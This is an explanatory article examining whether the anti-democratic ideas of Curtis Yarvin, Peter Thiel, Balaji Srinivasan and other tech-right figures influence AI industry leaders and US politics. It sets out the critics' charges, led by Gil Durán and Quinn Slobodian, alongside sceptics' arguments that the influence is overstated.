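# Do neoreactionary and "tech right" ideas among AI leaders threaten democracy?

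## What neoreactionary and tech right writers say about democracy

Neoreaction is an online school of political thought that rejects democracy and equality as ideals. Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer, began it in 2007 with a blog called *Unqualified Reservations*, written as "Mencius Moldbug". The English philosopher Nick Land later gave the movement its other name, the Dark Enlightenment. Few people outside the blogs paid attention until technology founders and investors moved towards the political right, many of them backing Donald Trump in 2024, and reporters noticed that some of them read Yarvin. Critics argue that his ideas have shaped the industry's leaders and, through them, the US government. Sceptics say that the influence is overstated, or that money and regulation explain the industry's politics better.

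People in this dispute tend to conflate three questions: who holds these ideas, whether the ideas changed what anyone did, and whether power would concentrate without them. The writers' own texts mainly help answer the first, and they show that these writers want quite different things.

"Tech right" usually refers to the founders and investors, few of whom call themselves neoreactionaries. Their move to the right is recent. In 2016, 80 percent of tech chief executives gave money to Hillary Clinton or her allied committees, according to a book review in the magazine Compact. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI and runs SpaceX, which sells launches and satellite service to governments. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which supplies data and AI software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, chairs its board and invests widely in technology. Marc Andreessen's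 venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, funds AI companies. Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is also an investor. Yarvin and Land are writers. None of these people heads OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so apart from Musk, the "AI leaders" in this debate are mostly funders and contractors.

### Replacing democracy

As the historian Joshua Tait reconstructs his argument, Yarvin holds that people by nature want power and that democracy is popular because it hands out small pieces of it. In this account, everyone then wants more, power divides further, and order decays. Yarvin himself calls democracy a "dangerous, malignant form of government". Emptywheel's *Introduction To Series On Curtis Yarvin* quotes both Tait's passage and Yarvin's remark.

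Yarvin argues that voters do not actually rule. In his view, the universities and the press do, because they jointly decide what may be believed. He calls them the Cathedral. Barba-Kay (2025), in *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment*, explains that Yarvin chose a religious term because he thinks a church specialises in telling people what to think, and because the secular, educated class would hate to hear that it belongs to one. Barba-Kay thinks much of the image's appeal is that it portrays everyone inside the Cathedral as captive to a creed, so those outside need not reason with them.

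Yarvin next argues against libertarians, his original camp, who try to shrink the state by weakening it. He thinks this backfires because a weakened authority either collapses into violence or grows to compensate. Matt McManus, a political scientist writing in Commonweal, quotes Yarvin's preference for a state that is "small, simple, and very strong".

Under neocameralism, Yarvin's proposed system of government, a company owns the country. Shareholders choose a chief executive, who has full authority, and residents are customers with no vote. The argument is that owners seeking profit will govern well without elections, because a well-run country is worth more than a badly run one. But courts can force an ordinary company's chief executive to obey the shareholders, and a sovereign company has no court above it. Yarvin's solution was to put cryptographic locks on the state's weapons and give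 the owners the keys, so that they could disable the weapons if the executive disobeyed. Anomaly UK's *checked power* (2016), a post from inside the neoreactionary scene, points out that shareholder control "absolutely requires" this scheme and doubts that it is practical. If that doubt is right, the shareholders couldn't remove the chief executive, who would be a dictator.

The other safeguard was competition between states. *Patchwork* (Moldbug, 2008), a collection of blog posts, describes a world of many small corporate states. Residents unhappy with one would move to another, as customers change shops, and the fear of losing them would discipline the rulers. This works only if rulers let residents leave and other states admit them, and a ruler with full authority is not obliged to do either.

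In a 2012 talk, *How to Reboot the US Government*, Yarvin proposed dismissing the civil service as the first step of regime change, under the slogan RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees". The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* describes this as a purge that clears the way for technocrats, and reports that Blake Masters and JD Vance both cited it favourably when they were running for the Senate. In 2020 Yarvin started a newsletter, *Gray Mirror*, to draft a book. Emptywheel's *The Beginnings of Curtis Yarvin* says he intended the book as a policy manual for the leader of the new regime.

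It matters whether an admirer of Yarvin has read his early or his later work. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* that Yarvin's early writing acknowledged the horror of twentieth-century dictatorships and tried, however fancifully, to fix their faults. Alexander says Yarvin abandoned both the  acknowledgment and the attempt once his ideas came near power, and embraced in Trump's movement the kind of populist anger he had once feared most.

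His writing in 2026 fits that description fairly well. In an August essay, he distinguishes "petty" politics, which runs on regular procedure and habitual obedience, from "grand" politics, in which any rule can change. Beauchamp (2026), in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, reads the essay as a plan for monarchist revolution, in which petty politics stalls and only tearing down the old rules can save the country. The Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the November midterms. In an essay dated the day after the vote, *The midterm postmortem*, Yarvin (2026) told them that they had lost because they believed elections were about issues. Parties are armies, he wrote, and the Republicans have "only one remaining election". He argued that a Democratic win in 2028 would probably bring a permanent one-party state, so a Republican win must destroy the Democratic Party "as an effective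 historical force".

In the essay, Yarvin argues that Trump should resign and let Vance run as the incumbent. He says a president can act with real power only if Congress rubber-stamps bills written in the White House, or if a new reading of the constitution makes the executive "not subject to the legislature or courts". He declines to speculate about what kind of republic should follow, comparing the question to castaways discussing how they want their steak cooked.

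Beauchamp objects that every election is a contest for power, so the talk of armies adds nothing, and that Yarvin gives no evidence that a one-party state is coming. House Democrats had just chosen Hakeem Jeffries, a moderate, as their candidate for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. These are good objections to Yarvin's reasoning, but they do less to weaken his recommendation to use one victory to end serious competition for office, because a reader who already fears the other party may not ask for evidence. Scholars disagree about whether Yarvin's ideas amount to a theory. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, finds something new in how Yarvin joins anti-democratic thought to a view of society as computation, while Barba-Kay considers the ideas incoherent and thinks the real invention is the style.

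Musk has written no treatise on democracy, but he has commented on the subject in interviews. In one released on December 6, 2026, the podcaster Tim Pool remarked that some people on the right want monarchy. Musk replied that it was "starting to look better all the time" and was perhaps underrated, though it depended on the monarch (Durante, 2026, *Elon Musk Suggests He's Open to Ditching Democracy*). He also said, "My bias is still towards Democracy". Less than three weeks earlier, he had told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that he was "ideologically quite moderate", a remark that *Elon Musk Isn't "MAGA"?* (Molloy, 2026) disputes. Together, the two interviews are decent evidence that Musk is losing faith in elections but poor evidence that he holds Yarvin's theory, since Pool raised the subject of monarchy and nothing in the exchange resembles neocameralism.

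### Leaving it

Political scientists, following the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguish "voice", trying to change an institution from within, from "exit", leaving it. Yarvin's patchwork relies on exit once its states are established. Other writers propose exit alone, which doesn't require overthrowing a government.

*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writers William Rees-Mogg and James Dale Davidson, is a shared early influence on these writers. It predicted that digital networks would let wealthy, talented people move their money and work beyond the reach of tax collectors. Large nation states would lose revenue and break up into smaller polities, which would have to compete for such people as customers. Voters play little part in this prediction, because a majority that votes to tax the rich can collect little from them once they have left.

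Thiel, who later invested in Yarvin's software company, took up the theme in a 2009 essay for *Cato Unbound*, a libertarian think tank's online journal. Critics most often quote the sentence "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He argued that "capitalist democracy" had become a contradiction in terms since 1920 because the number of welfare recipients had grown and women had gained the vote, and both groups were tough for libertarians. He proposed escaping politics altogether, into cyberspace, outer space or settlements at sea. After an outcry, he added that it would be absurd to suggest taking the vote away from women and that he did not think any class of people should lose it, but that he had little hope that voting would make things better.

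The clarification answers only part of the charge. Unlike Yarvin, Thiel was not proposing to abolish elections, but he had concluded that they produce the wrong results and that people like him should put themselves beyond their reach. He had already backed an attempt to do this. Arena's *Building Atlantis* describes the Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman founded in 2008 with Thiel's support to build self-governing communities in international waters.

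By 2020 Thiel had doubts about the prediction itself. According to Compact, he wrote in his introduction to a new edition of *The Sovereign Individual* that the biggest development since the book came out was the rise of China, a large and thoroughly statist power. He also wrote that "AI is communist", meaning that AI favours big centralised states and might even let one of them control a whole economy, whereas cryptocurrency favours decentralisation.

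Srinivasan's *The Network State* (2022) proposes a more practical plan, in which an online community forms around a shared purpose, learns to act together, buys land in different countries and finally seeks recognition as a country itself. According to The Point, he relies on a comparison with Palau, which has about 18,000 residents and a negligible economy but the same legal sovereignty as any other country. Many online groups have more members than that. Srinivasan regards a network state as based on a stronger form of consent than majority rule, because every member has chosen to join.

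The movement now spends much of its time lobbying existing governments. Venis (2026), in *No Country for Tech Bros*, describes insiders drafting proposals for "Freedom Cities", special economic zones on federal land, and flying to Trump's Florida residence to promote them. Próspera, a Thiel-backed charter city, was in a legal fight with the Honduran government when the Trump administration supported a right-wing candidate in that country's election. Venis infers that the administration's aim was to protect the zone.

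Mike Brock, an essayist who has debated Yarvin, thinks this dependence is fatal to the idea. In *The Tech Right Is Over* (2026), he points out that wherever the investor goes, somebody has to recognise his property, enforce his contracts and keep the electricity on. His example is Argentina, where Thiel moved his family in April 2026 and where the government proposed to guarantee foreign investors thirty years without regulatory change. (Opponents call it the Peter Thiel law, but no evidence shows that he drafted or lobbied for it.) Such a promise is worth something only if the state is strong enough to bind future governments. The investor still needs a state, Brock says, but escapes having to negotiate with people who have equal standing to refuse. Communities also develop forms of government from within. The law paper *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (2025) observes that online communities above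 a moderate size all tend to develop a bureaucracy for moderating content.

Srinivasan opened his own experiment, the Network School, in 2024 as a 90-day pilot for about 100 people in Forest City, a mostly unfinished development in Malaysia near Singapore. He expanded it into a year-long programme in 2025. For $1,500 a month, members got lodging, meals, a gym and technology workshops. In July 2026 a social media video drew attention to the school, and allegations spread that Israelis had entered on second passports (Malaysia does not recognise Israel). *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) reports that investigators found no passport violations. The city council still revoked the school's business licence on July 21, citing breaches of its licensing conditions. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty*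 (2026) concluded that would-be digital states depend on whoever governs the land they occupy.

The day after the closure, Srinivasan signed an agreement with Kazakhstan, which offered faster visas. The new campus opened in Astana by early September, according to Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026). In November the country's president received Srinivasan and welcomed the launch, according to Kemelova's *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch* (2026). One government expelled the project and another competed to host it, which is roughly the market in jurisdictions promised in *The Sovereign Individual*. But the school has no more sovereignty under its new host than it had before, and Compact describes Kazakhstan as a notoriously corrupt petrostate, which is hardly the kind of host the theory's proponents had in mind.

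### Outrunning it

Much earlier, as an academic in the 1990s, Nick Land argued that capitalism and technology form a single self-reinforcing process, which human purposes at most fuel and do not steer. His long online essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) combined this idea with Yarvin's politics and quotes Thiel's 2009 sentence as a milestone. Land argues that democracy traps politicians and voters in a bidding contest in which each side gains by consuming now what a patient society would have invested. He concludes, in a line Barba-Kay quotes, that democracy is "not merely doomed, it is doom itself". Land also takes up claims about race and inherited intelligence, and looks forward to humans re-engineering themselves into something else, a future in which Barba-Kay notes he advises readers to "think face tentacles".

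Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared online in 2022 and holds that technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible with little regulation. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as "Beff Jezos". According to the founding posts, physics favours the growth of intelligence, so attempts to hold AI back are both harmful and futile. Land's influence is plain enough in the name, in the faith in a process that nobody directs, and in a stated lack of attachment to biological humans as the carriers of intelligence. But e/acc leaves out the monarch, the racial theory and the attack on elections. Verdon's stated political fear is that a government or a few companies will gain central control of AI, which is nearly the opposite of supporting a monarch.

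Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) brought the outlook to a far larger audience. It ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos and Land, but also Adam Smith, the computing pioneer Ada Lovelace, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian futurist who helped write the founding manifesto of fascism. Yarvin is not on the list. Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" but says the machine serves humans, which Land would not say. He explicitly favours liberal democracy, arguing that technologically strong democracies protect liberty and peace, while technologically weak ones lose to autocracies. He also lists authoritarianism among the manifesto's enemies.

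The manifesto's passage on liberal democracies does not express a neoreactionary belief, and critics who cite the list of saints tend to leave that passage out. The trouble lies in another claim, which Drezner (2025) picks out in *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously?*, that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI would have prevented them but was delayed. If that were true, a legislature that voted to slow AI down would be killing people, and a majority would have no more right to do that than to order any other killing. The manifesto never draws this conclusion, but a reader who accepts its premise will find it hard to say what voters may still decide about AI.

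### Allying with the state

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, a lawyer at Palantir, argue that Silicon Valley grew out of government research, forgot what it owed the state and turned its talent to consumer apps. They want it to work with the government on national goals again, as scientists did under Franklin Roosevelt during the Second World War and later in the Cold War. The industry, they write, has "an affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". Karp's biographer Michael Steinberger, quoted in Compact, reports that Karp always described Palantir's mission as defending the West and liberal democracy. Karp has even argued that effective counterterrorism protects democracy, since illiberal parties gain support when people are afraid.

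Nothing in Karp and Zamiska's argument is hostile to elections. Their critics ask who would hold an engineering elite accountable once it had joined the state. Compact notes that Karp and Zamiska call for a new governing partnership without saying what it should serve, and cites Tanner Greer's judgement that such an elite would need institutions and traditions to bind it to the nation. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) says the book's chapter on policing portrays critics of facial recognition as aloof from the dangers ordinary Americans face, and critics of armed police drones as afraid of the unknown. The essay argues that this caricature reduces a complex moral problem to a simple choice, a habit Karp and Zamiska deplore in others. It adds that Palantir, like any public company, answers to shareholders, so its principles will last only as long as they are profitable.

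The Liberties essay finds a franker version of the argument in "The Straussian Moment", which Thiel wrote for a 2004 conference. Thiel asks how the liberal West can survive enemies willing to die for their beliefs. He considers the answer of Carl Schmitt, the Nazi jurist who held that politics comes down to telling friends from enemies, but does not adopt it, because the West would lose its identity if it did. He seems to prefer a "middle course" from the philosopher Leo Strauss, in which a decent society does what survival requires and keeps some of it hidden. Thiel closes by advising statesmen to side with peace in every close case. But voters cannot judge actions that are hidden from them, and the secrecy would cover surveillance and intelligence work, which is Palantir's business.

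### Where they collide

These programmes conflict. Karp wants technology companies to strengthen the American state. Srinivasan is building places for people to go when it fails. Yarvin would keep a strong state but end the public's role in it, and he now regards ordinary governing as a distraction from the one election he thinks counts.

AI sharpens the conflict. If Thiel was right in 2020 that AI favours large centralised states, then e/acc, by speeding up AI, strengthens the states that exit was supposed to escape. Compact's reviewer thinks much of the industry has already accepted an alliance with the national security state as a condition of leading in AI. *Cyberlibertarianism*, a book by the late scholar David Golumbia covered in the same review, traces an older belief that digital technology should be beyond the oversight of democratic governments. Srinivasan and Andreessen still argue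 in that tradition, but Karp rejects its aloofness from government.

The programmes also share backers. Thiel has put money into both leaving the state and arming it, through seasteading and through Palantir, which he chairs. Palantir was already about six years old when he wrote in 2009 about escaping politics altogether.

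## The case that these ideas threaten democracy

The fullest version of the charge comes from Gil Durán, a Californian journalist who spent more than a decade working for Democratic politicians, including Jerry Brown and Kamala Harris. During San Francisco's recall elections of 2021 and 2022, he noticed technology investors spending heavily and could not work out why they were so right-wing. Benson, in *It's all AI and bots and space travel*, describes how a review of a book by the historian Quinn Slobodian led Durán to the network state, and how he went on to write a five-part series for The New Republic. Someone in the crypto industry then told him that people there had been calling these investors "the Nerd Reich" for years. Durán used the name for his newsletter and for the book he published in August 2026.

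### Durán's charge

Durán argues that a small circle of billionaires believes technology will make democracy obsolete and intends to govern in its place. In Fresh Air's *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'*, he agrees with his interviewer that damage to democracy is these men's goal, not a side effect of chasing profit. He had given his reason in 2024 in The New Republic's *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas*, where he wrote that taxes and regulation are "only part of the story" because Thiel and Musk already have money and now want power.

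Durán calls this politics "tech fascism". In Democracy Now!'s *The Nerd Reich* (2026), he says that companies and the state are merging with each other and with apocalyptic religion, and that this is the heart of fascism. The religion comes partly from Thiel, who has begun lecturing on the Antichrist. Durán adds that fascism imposes a moral order, in this case with wealthy white Western men at the top. Historians usually look for a mass movement and organised violence as well. Durán's description requires neither, so it would also fit many oligarchies that are not usually called fascist.

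Durán thinks the plan began with *The Sovereign Individual*, which he says also predicted that automation would destroy most jobs and enrich the few investors who saw it coming. He says Thiel credits the book with inspiring PayPal and passed its ideas on to other founders. In Durán's account, the next step was to capture a government. On a 2023 podcast, Srinivasan described a "gray tribe" of technology people joining the "red tribe" of Republicans to drive the Democrats out of San Francisco. Durán thinks the industry's alliance with Trump applies the same strategy nationally. He points to a 2024 conference in San Francisco where people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, shared the stage with venture capitalists. Under the plan he describes, the allies would use their power to purge the civil service and set aside land for privately governed cities. One such project,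 Praxis, looked for a site on the Mediterranean, then turned to Greenland while Trump was threatening to take it.

Anyone can check the essays and podcasts Durán cites, which is a strength of his case. He says none of his material came from secret documents. When his article on Srinivasan spread in 2024, people accused him of inventing the story and threatened to sue, although he had linked to the videos.

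Durán's reading of those sources is less secure. In 2008 Yarvin wrote that a city might turn unproductive residents into fuel for its buses, said he was joking, and then described his actual aim as a "humane alternative to genocide", by which he meant permanent solitary confinement in virtual reality. Durán treats the joke as a disguised confession. He doesn't need to, because the aim Yarvin went on to describe is bad enough, and a critic who treats denials as disguise has no way to find out that he is wrong. Durán also counts both the industry's move into Trump's government and its attempts to found territories elsewhere as forms of the network state, though these could be either parts of one plan or the work of different people with different aims.

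When the Politico reporter Ian Ward raised that problem in WBUR's *JD Vance and the rise of the 'New Right'* (2024), Durán granted that the factions disagree but said that there was a plan, Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's programme for a second Trump term. Project 2025 is good evidence that the factions had found a common project, but weak evidence that Silicon Valley wrote the programme.

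The economist Luigi Zingales suggests a motive more closely tied to AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* (2025), he says the industry's leaders expect AI to disrupt society severely within a few years. He argues that if they value progress above everything else, they will want an authoritarian government to suppress the people who lose out, much as British troops put down the Luddites. Zingales admits that he is attributing this reasoning to them and may be completely wrong. He also thinks that most people come to believe whatever suits their interests, and that Andreessen would pass a lie-detector test. If so, the beliefs are sincere but grew out of those interests, and the ideas are a poor explanation of the politics.

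### Zones, heirs and infrastructure

Slobodian, whose book prompted Durán's work, makes a different argument that doesn't depend on Yarvin. *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) describes the places free-market thinkers admired, such as Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai, and the world's thousands of special economic zones. In these zones, a state suspends some of its ordinary laws, usually on tax, labour or customs. The country keeps its parliament, but firms can threaten to move into a zone unless they get similar terms outside it. With enough zones, voters would control very little, even without a coup or anyone arguing against elections. Governments created most of these zones for commercial reasons.

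Zones are not inherently bad for democracy. Zingales points out that Deng Xiaoping tested in Shenzhen what had worked in Hong Kong, then extended it to the rest of China. He objects to zones that let rich people isolate themselves, for instance by replacing juries with private arbitration, which tends to favour the rich. A fair test is whether the public can close a zone it dislikes. Honduras is discouraging because its supreme court declared zones like Próspera unconstitutional and its legislature banned them, but the investors kept fighting.

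In *Hayek's Bastards* (2025), Slobodian argues that an important part of today's far right grew out of neoliberalism, the free-market movement around the economist Friedrich Hayek, rather than in revolt against it. As the United States Studies Centre summarises the book, opposition to equality became central to American conservatism once the threat of communism had receded, and some conservatives returned to claims that innate biological differences justify inequality. Yarvin is an heir to this history. Kofman (2025), in *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin*, the Spanish edition of a New Yorker profile, reports that he was close to becoming a libertarian when he read Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an economist who argues that monarchy protects liberty better than democracy does. Other readers of Hoppe could have reached the same views without Yarvin.

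Slobodian then turned to Musk in *Muskism* (2026), written with the technology writer Ben Tarnoff. The book takes its method from the study of Fordism. Scholars of Fordism looked past Henry Ford's personality to the society that his way of making cars required. In Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power*, Slobodian says a historian cannot explain Musk by the books, anime or video games he consumed. He argues that Musk's ideology came out of his business model, and that Musk sees whatever stands in its way as a bug in the code. The United States Studies Centre's review gives more weight to science fiction, gaming and the apartheid South Africa of Musk's youth. Neither account gives Yarvin a role in shaping Musk's ideology.

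One element of Muskism is what the two writers call "sovereignty as a service". A government that needs to launch satellites or keep its army online buys the capability from Musk's companies. It gets the service sooner than it could have built one, but then depends on Musk's decisions. In 2023, Musk said he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine's elected government, which was at war with Russia, to switch on his Starlink satellite service as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because Ukraine evidently meant to attack the Russian fleet there.

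Musk also spends directly on elections. The United States Studies Centre puts his spending on the 2024 race at more than $290 million, compared with $322 million for Trump's entire 2016 campaign.

The harder it is for governments to stop depending on Musk, the stronger this argument is. Slobodian himself lists remedies, including antitrust enforcement and switching to rivals such as Blue Origin for rockets. Musk has little leverage over governments that can switch to a rival nearly as good, but where no such rival exists, an election changes less than one might hope. The United States Studies Centre's reviewer thought that Democratic victories in 2026 and 2028 would probably weaken Muskism, but a new majority in Congress would not give the government another supplier. If Musk revered elections, he would be less alarming, but governments would still depend on him just as much.

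### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, see the danger in the beliefs behind AI research. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) groups seven movements under an acronym they coined: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in various ways, to enhanced humans, superhuman machines and the settlement of space. Rationalism is an online community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruism tries to do the most good per dollar, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres say these movements share origins, members and funders, and together drive the race to build general AI.

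The claimed link to eugenics runs through transhumanism. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists wanted states to control who had children, and some governments sterilised people by force. A later version left the choice of genetic improvements to individuals. Julian Huxley, who led the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle inherited from eugenics both the habit of ranking people by intelligence and the hope of a superior successor, and that general AI is the latest form of that hope. They also argue that a small, wealthy group is deciding what everyone's future should be, and using the promise of utopia to excuse the harm its products do now.

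An obvious objection is that the acronym groups together people who oppose each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central figure of rationalism, called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Andreessen's manifesto of the same year lists "existential risk", the main worry of Yudkowsky and many longtermists, among the slogans of a campaign against technology. Torres has replied that this is a family dispute, since both camps think general AI could bring about a utopia and differ over how to get there safely. That may be fair as intellectual history, but whether a legislature may stop the technology matters a great deal for democracy, and the two camps want opposite things on that question. Huxley's career also doesn't show what anyone alive today believes. Most of the seven movements don't oppose elections, so even if Gebru and Torres are right, they have found an industry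 that answers to too few people, which is a different complaint from Durán's.

### From the blog to the White House

Durán's case, unlike Slobodian's, depends on showing that ideas from Yarvin's blog reached people in power. When Fresh Air's interviewer noted that, by Durán's own account, it is not clear Trump has ever heard of Yarvin, Durán answered that donors carried the ideas to Washington. Reporters have documented several links, but reading Yarvin, befriending him, funding him, citing him and acting on his advice are different things.

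Thiel's friendship with Yarvin is well established. Kofman reports that Thiel and Srinivasan both got to know Yarvin after reading his blog. She also obtained a 2014 email in which Thiel asked Yarvin how dangerous it was for people to connect the two of them. Thiel took comfort in thinking that their opponents would not believe in a conspiracy if they saw one, and that those opponents sounded crazy when they alleged such links. So he knew the association could hurt him. The quoted lines don't show what, if anything, the two were doing together. In 2016 Yarvin watched the election results with Thiel, and afterwards described him in an email as "fully enlightened" and careful about showing it. Yarvin was boasting to a third person, and Thiel has not said as much himself.

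Thiel may not have learned his doubts about democracy from Yarvin. According to Durán, he got them from *The Sovereign Individual* a decade before Yarvin began to blog, and the two met only after Yarvin had publicly defended Thiel's 2009 essay. Thiel could have been reading the blog before they met, but the order of events suggests that he befriended someone who already agreed with him.

Andreessen Horowitz and Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in Tlon, the software company Yarvin co-founded to rebuild the internet as a decentralised system. Durán says Thiel's backing is the only reason anyone has heard of Yarvin. It probably helped give him time and standing, but venture capitalists back many odd founders, and the investment in Tlon did not fund a political programme.

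Vance would very likely not be vice president without Thiel. He heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011 and called the talk "the most significant moment" of his time there, according to the University of Queensland's *Libertarian tech titan Peter Thiel helped make JD Vance* (2025). He later worked at Mithril Capital, which Thiel co-founded, and then started his own fund with money from Thiel and Andreessen. Thiel spent $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, helped him win Trump's endorsement, and in 2024 pressed Trump to choose him as running mate. According to the same article, Vance's intellectual debt to Thiel is mostly the idea that technological stagnation has caused national decline, which is more Thiel's theme than Yarvin's.

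The best evidence of Yarvin's own influence is an interview that Vance gave to the podcaster Jack Murphy in September 2021, while running for the Senate. Vanity Fair's *Inside the New Right, Where Peter Thiel Is Placing His Biggest Bets* (2022) gives the context. Murphy asked how to remove America's leadership class, and Vance began by bringing up "this guy Curtis Yarvin", whose writing he said had dealt with such questions. One option, he went on, was to accept that the whole system would collapse and save what one could, but he found that too gloomy. He preferred to "seize the institutions of the left" and use them against the people who ran them. His "one piece of advice" for a re-elected Trump was to fire every mid-level bureaucrat and civil servant and "replace them with our people". If the courts objected, Trump should do as Andrew Jackson supposedly had, and tell the country that the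 chief justice "has made his ruling. Now let him enforce it."

Vance plainly knew Yarvin's work and expected Murphy's listeners to know it too. But he names Yarvin when he opens the subject, and he offers the advice as his own. His plan also differs from Yarvin's in that he would keep the existing agencies and change the people in them. In the version WBUR broadcast, Vance says he is sympathetic to eliminating the administrative state, then proposes that conservatives "just seize" it instead. In a 2020 clip from the same programme, Yarvin wants a president to work around the existing executive branch, build a new one with all the power and retire the old staff. Vance's advice about the courts is more serious, whoever thought of it, and Vanity Fair's reporter called the whole proposal a description of a coup.

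Blake Masters, Thiel's other Senate candidate that year, who lost his race, was more direct. When he was asked at a meeting of Arizona retirees how he would "drain the swamp", he said a friend had an acronym, RAGE, which stood for "Retire All Government Employees", and the audience cheered.

Accounts of how well Vance and Yarvin know each other conflict. Vanity Fair called them friends and reported that Yarvin went to a private dinner with Vance in 2021, but Yarvin has denied being Vance's friend or an influence on him (Del Valle, *JD Vance thinks monarchists have some good ideas*, 2024). Yarvin later said that he had met Vance once since the 2024 election, at a party where the vice president greeted him as a "reactionary fascist" (The Nerd Reich, *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'*). Vance's office did not respond to WBUR's interview request. Ward, who had interviewed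 many young conservatives, told WBUR that Vance cites such writers partly to signal that he belongs to their world, and doubted that Vance takes specific policies from any of them.

Andreessen cites Yarvin more warmly. Ravitch's *The Philosopher Crackpot Who Hates Democracy and Influences Powerful Tech Bros* (2025) quotes the New Yorker's report that Andreessen invoked his "good friend" Yarvin on the need for a founder-like figure to take charge of an "out of control" bureaucracy. At the time, Andreessen was informally advising DOGE, the cost-cutting project that Musk led in 2025. Yarvin had already suggested, in 2008, that someone like Steve Jobs or Andreessen become a national chief executive. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* argues that Yarvin gave the tech right permission more than new ideas. Kofman's *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (The New Yorker, 2025) describes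 Yarvin's influence on the right as great, but says he gets many of his ideas from talking to powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington. If so, his writing resembles theirs partly because he is repeating their opinions.

Michael Anton, the State Department's director of policy planning in 2025, is a friend of Yarvin's and once hosted a podcast conversation in which Yarvin argued that a Caesar would have to close Harvard. Hosting that conversation is far from carrying out the idea. Andrew Kloster, who became general counsel of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees the civil service, has said that replacing civil servants with loyalists could help Trump defeat "the Cathedral". His case is more telling because he used Yarvin's term when describing a policy like Yarvin's, and his job put him in a position to help carry it out. The only evidence about junior staff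 is anonymous testimony. A DOGE adviser told the Washington Post that "everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin", a remark reprinted in The Nerd Reich's *'Yarvin is the brain' behind DOGE, Washington Post reports* (2025). Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many of those readers would have acted differently without him.

### How the story spread

TechCrunch identified Yarvin as Moldbug in 2013, and The Baffler warned a year later that his ideas were spreading among people like Thiel. Few others took notice until September 2021, when Yarvin appeared on Tucker Carlson's streaming show and called himself a monarchist. Carlson "didn't bat an eye", according to The Conversation's *An antidemocratic philosophy called neoreaction is creeping into GOP politics*. Vanity Fair published a long report in the spring of 2022, and Vox published a profile later that year. The Intercept was already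 worried in 2022 that such attention could give a "ragtag cohort" more power than it would otherwise have. Ward put the core of the New Right, the wider movement around Vance, at only one or two hundred people.

Interest jumped in July 2024, when Trump chose Vance as his running mate. Durán's New Republic article appeared within days, and WBUR, The Verge and The Information took up the subject over the following months. In January 2025 Yarvin attended an inaugural gala in Washington, and the New York Times published a long interview with him, *Curtis Yarvin Says Democracy Is Done. Powerful Conservatives Are Listening*, which introduced him as someone who had written for years in relative obscurity. Yarvin told Kofman, whose New Yorker profile of him came out in June, that his main aim in the Times interview had been not to damage any of his relationships. Durán complains that the large newspapers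 covered the subject too late, and he has a point, because voters had already elected Vance by the time most of them could have read about Yarvin.

The coverage grew faster than the evidence, with Vanity Fair, The New Republic, WBUR, Chicago Booth Review, the New Yorker and Democracy Now! all quoting or describing the same few minutes of Vance talking to Murphy in 2021. Kofman's profile did add new evidence with Thiel's 2014 email, which shows that a powerful reader was anxious to keep his distance in public.

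## The case that the influence is overstated

Few sceptics deny that powerful people have read Yarvin. They doubt that reading him changed what those people did.

### Cause or excuse

In January 2025, just after the New York Times published its interview with Yarvin, the journalist Max Read wrote in his newsletter that he suspected much of the writing about Yarvin gets the direction of influence backwards. In his view, Thiel already wanted power, and Yarvin gives him intellectual cover for wanting it.

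Read's main reason is that Yarvin's themes are old. American conservatives have complained about bureaucracy and liberal universities, and argued for a stronger president, for about forty years. Yarvin's influence could explain why Trump fires officials, but so could business lobbying, older conservative writers or Trump's temperament. An action that fits all these explanations is not evidence for any one of them. To show that Yarvin mattered, a reporter would have to find something his followers did that other conservatives would not have done, and Read thinks such cases are rare.

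Yarvin himself claimed only modest influence when he spoke to the Times. When the interviewer pressed him to name someone he had sent material to during the presidential transition, he named Andreessen, who had received an extract from a 1930s diary about how Franklin Roosevelt ran a cabinet meeting. Yarvin isn't a neutral witness, and Read suspects he played himself down as a favour to Vance and Trump. But Yarvin also said his ideas spread mostly through "the staffers who swim in this very online soup", which Read finds believable. This is a smaller claim than the one critics make about Thiel and Vance, but it still matters because junior staff do much of a government's daily work.

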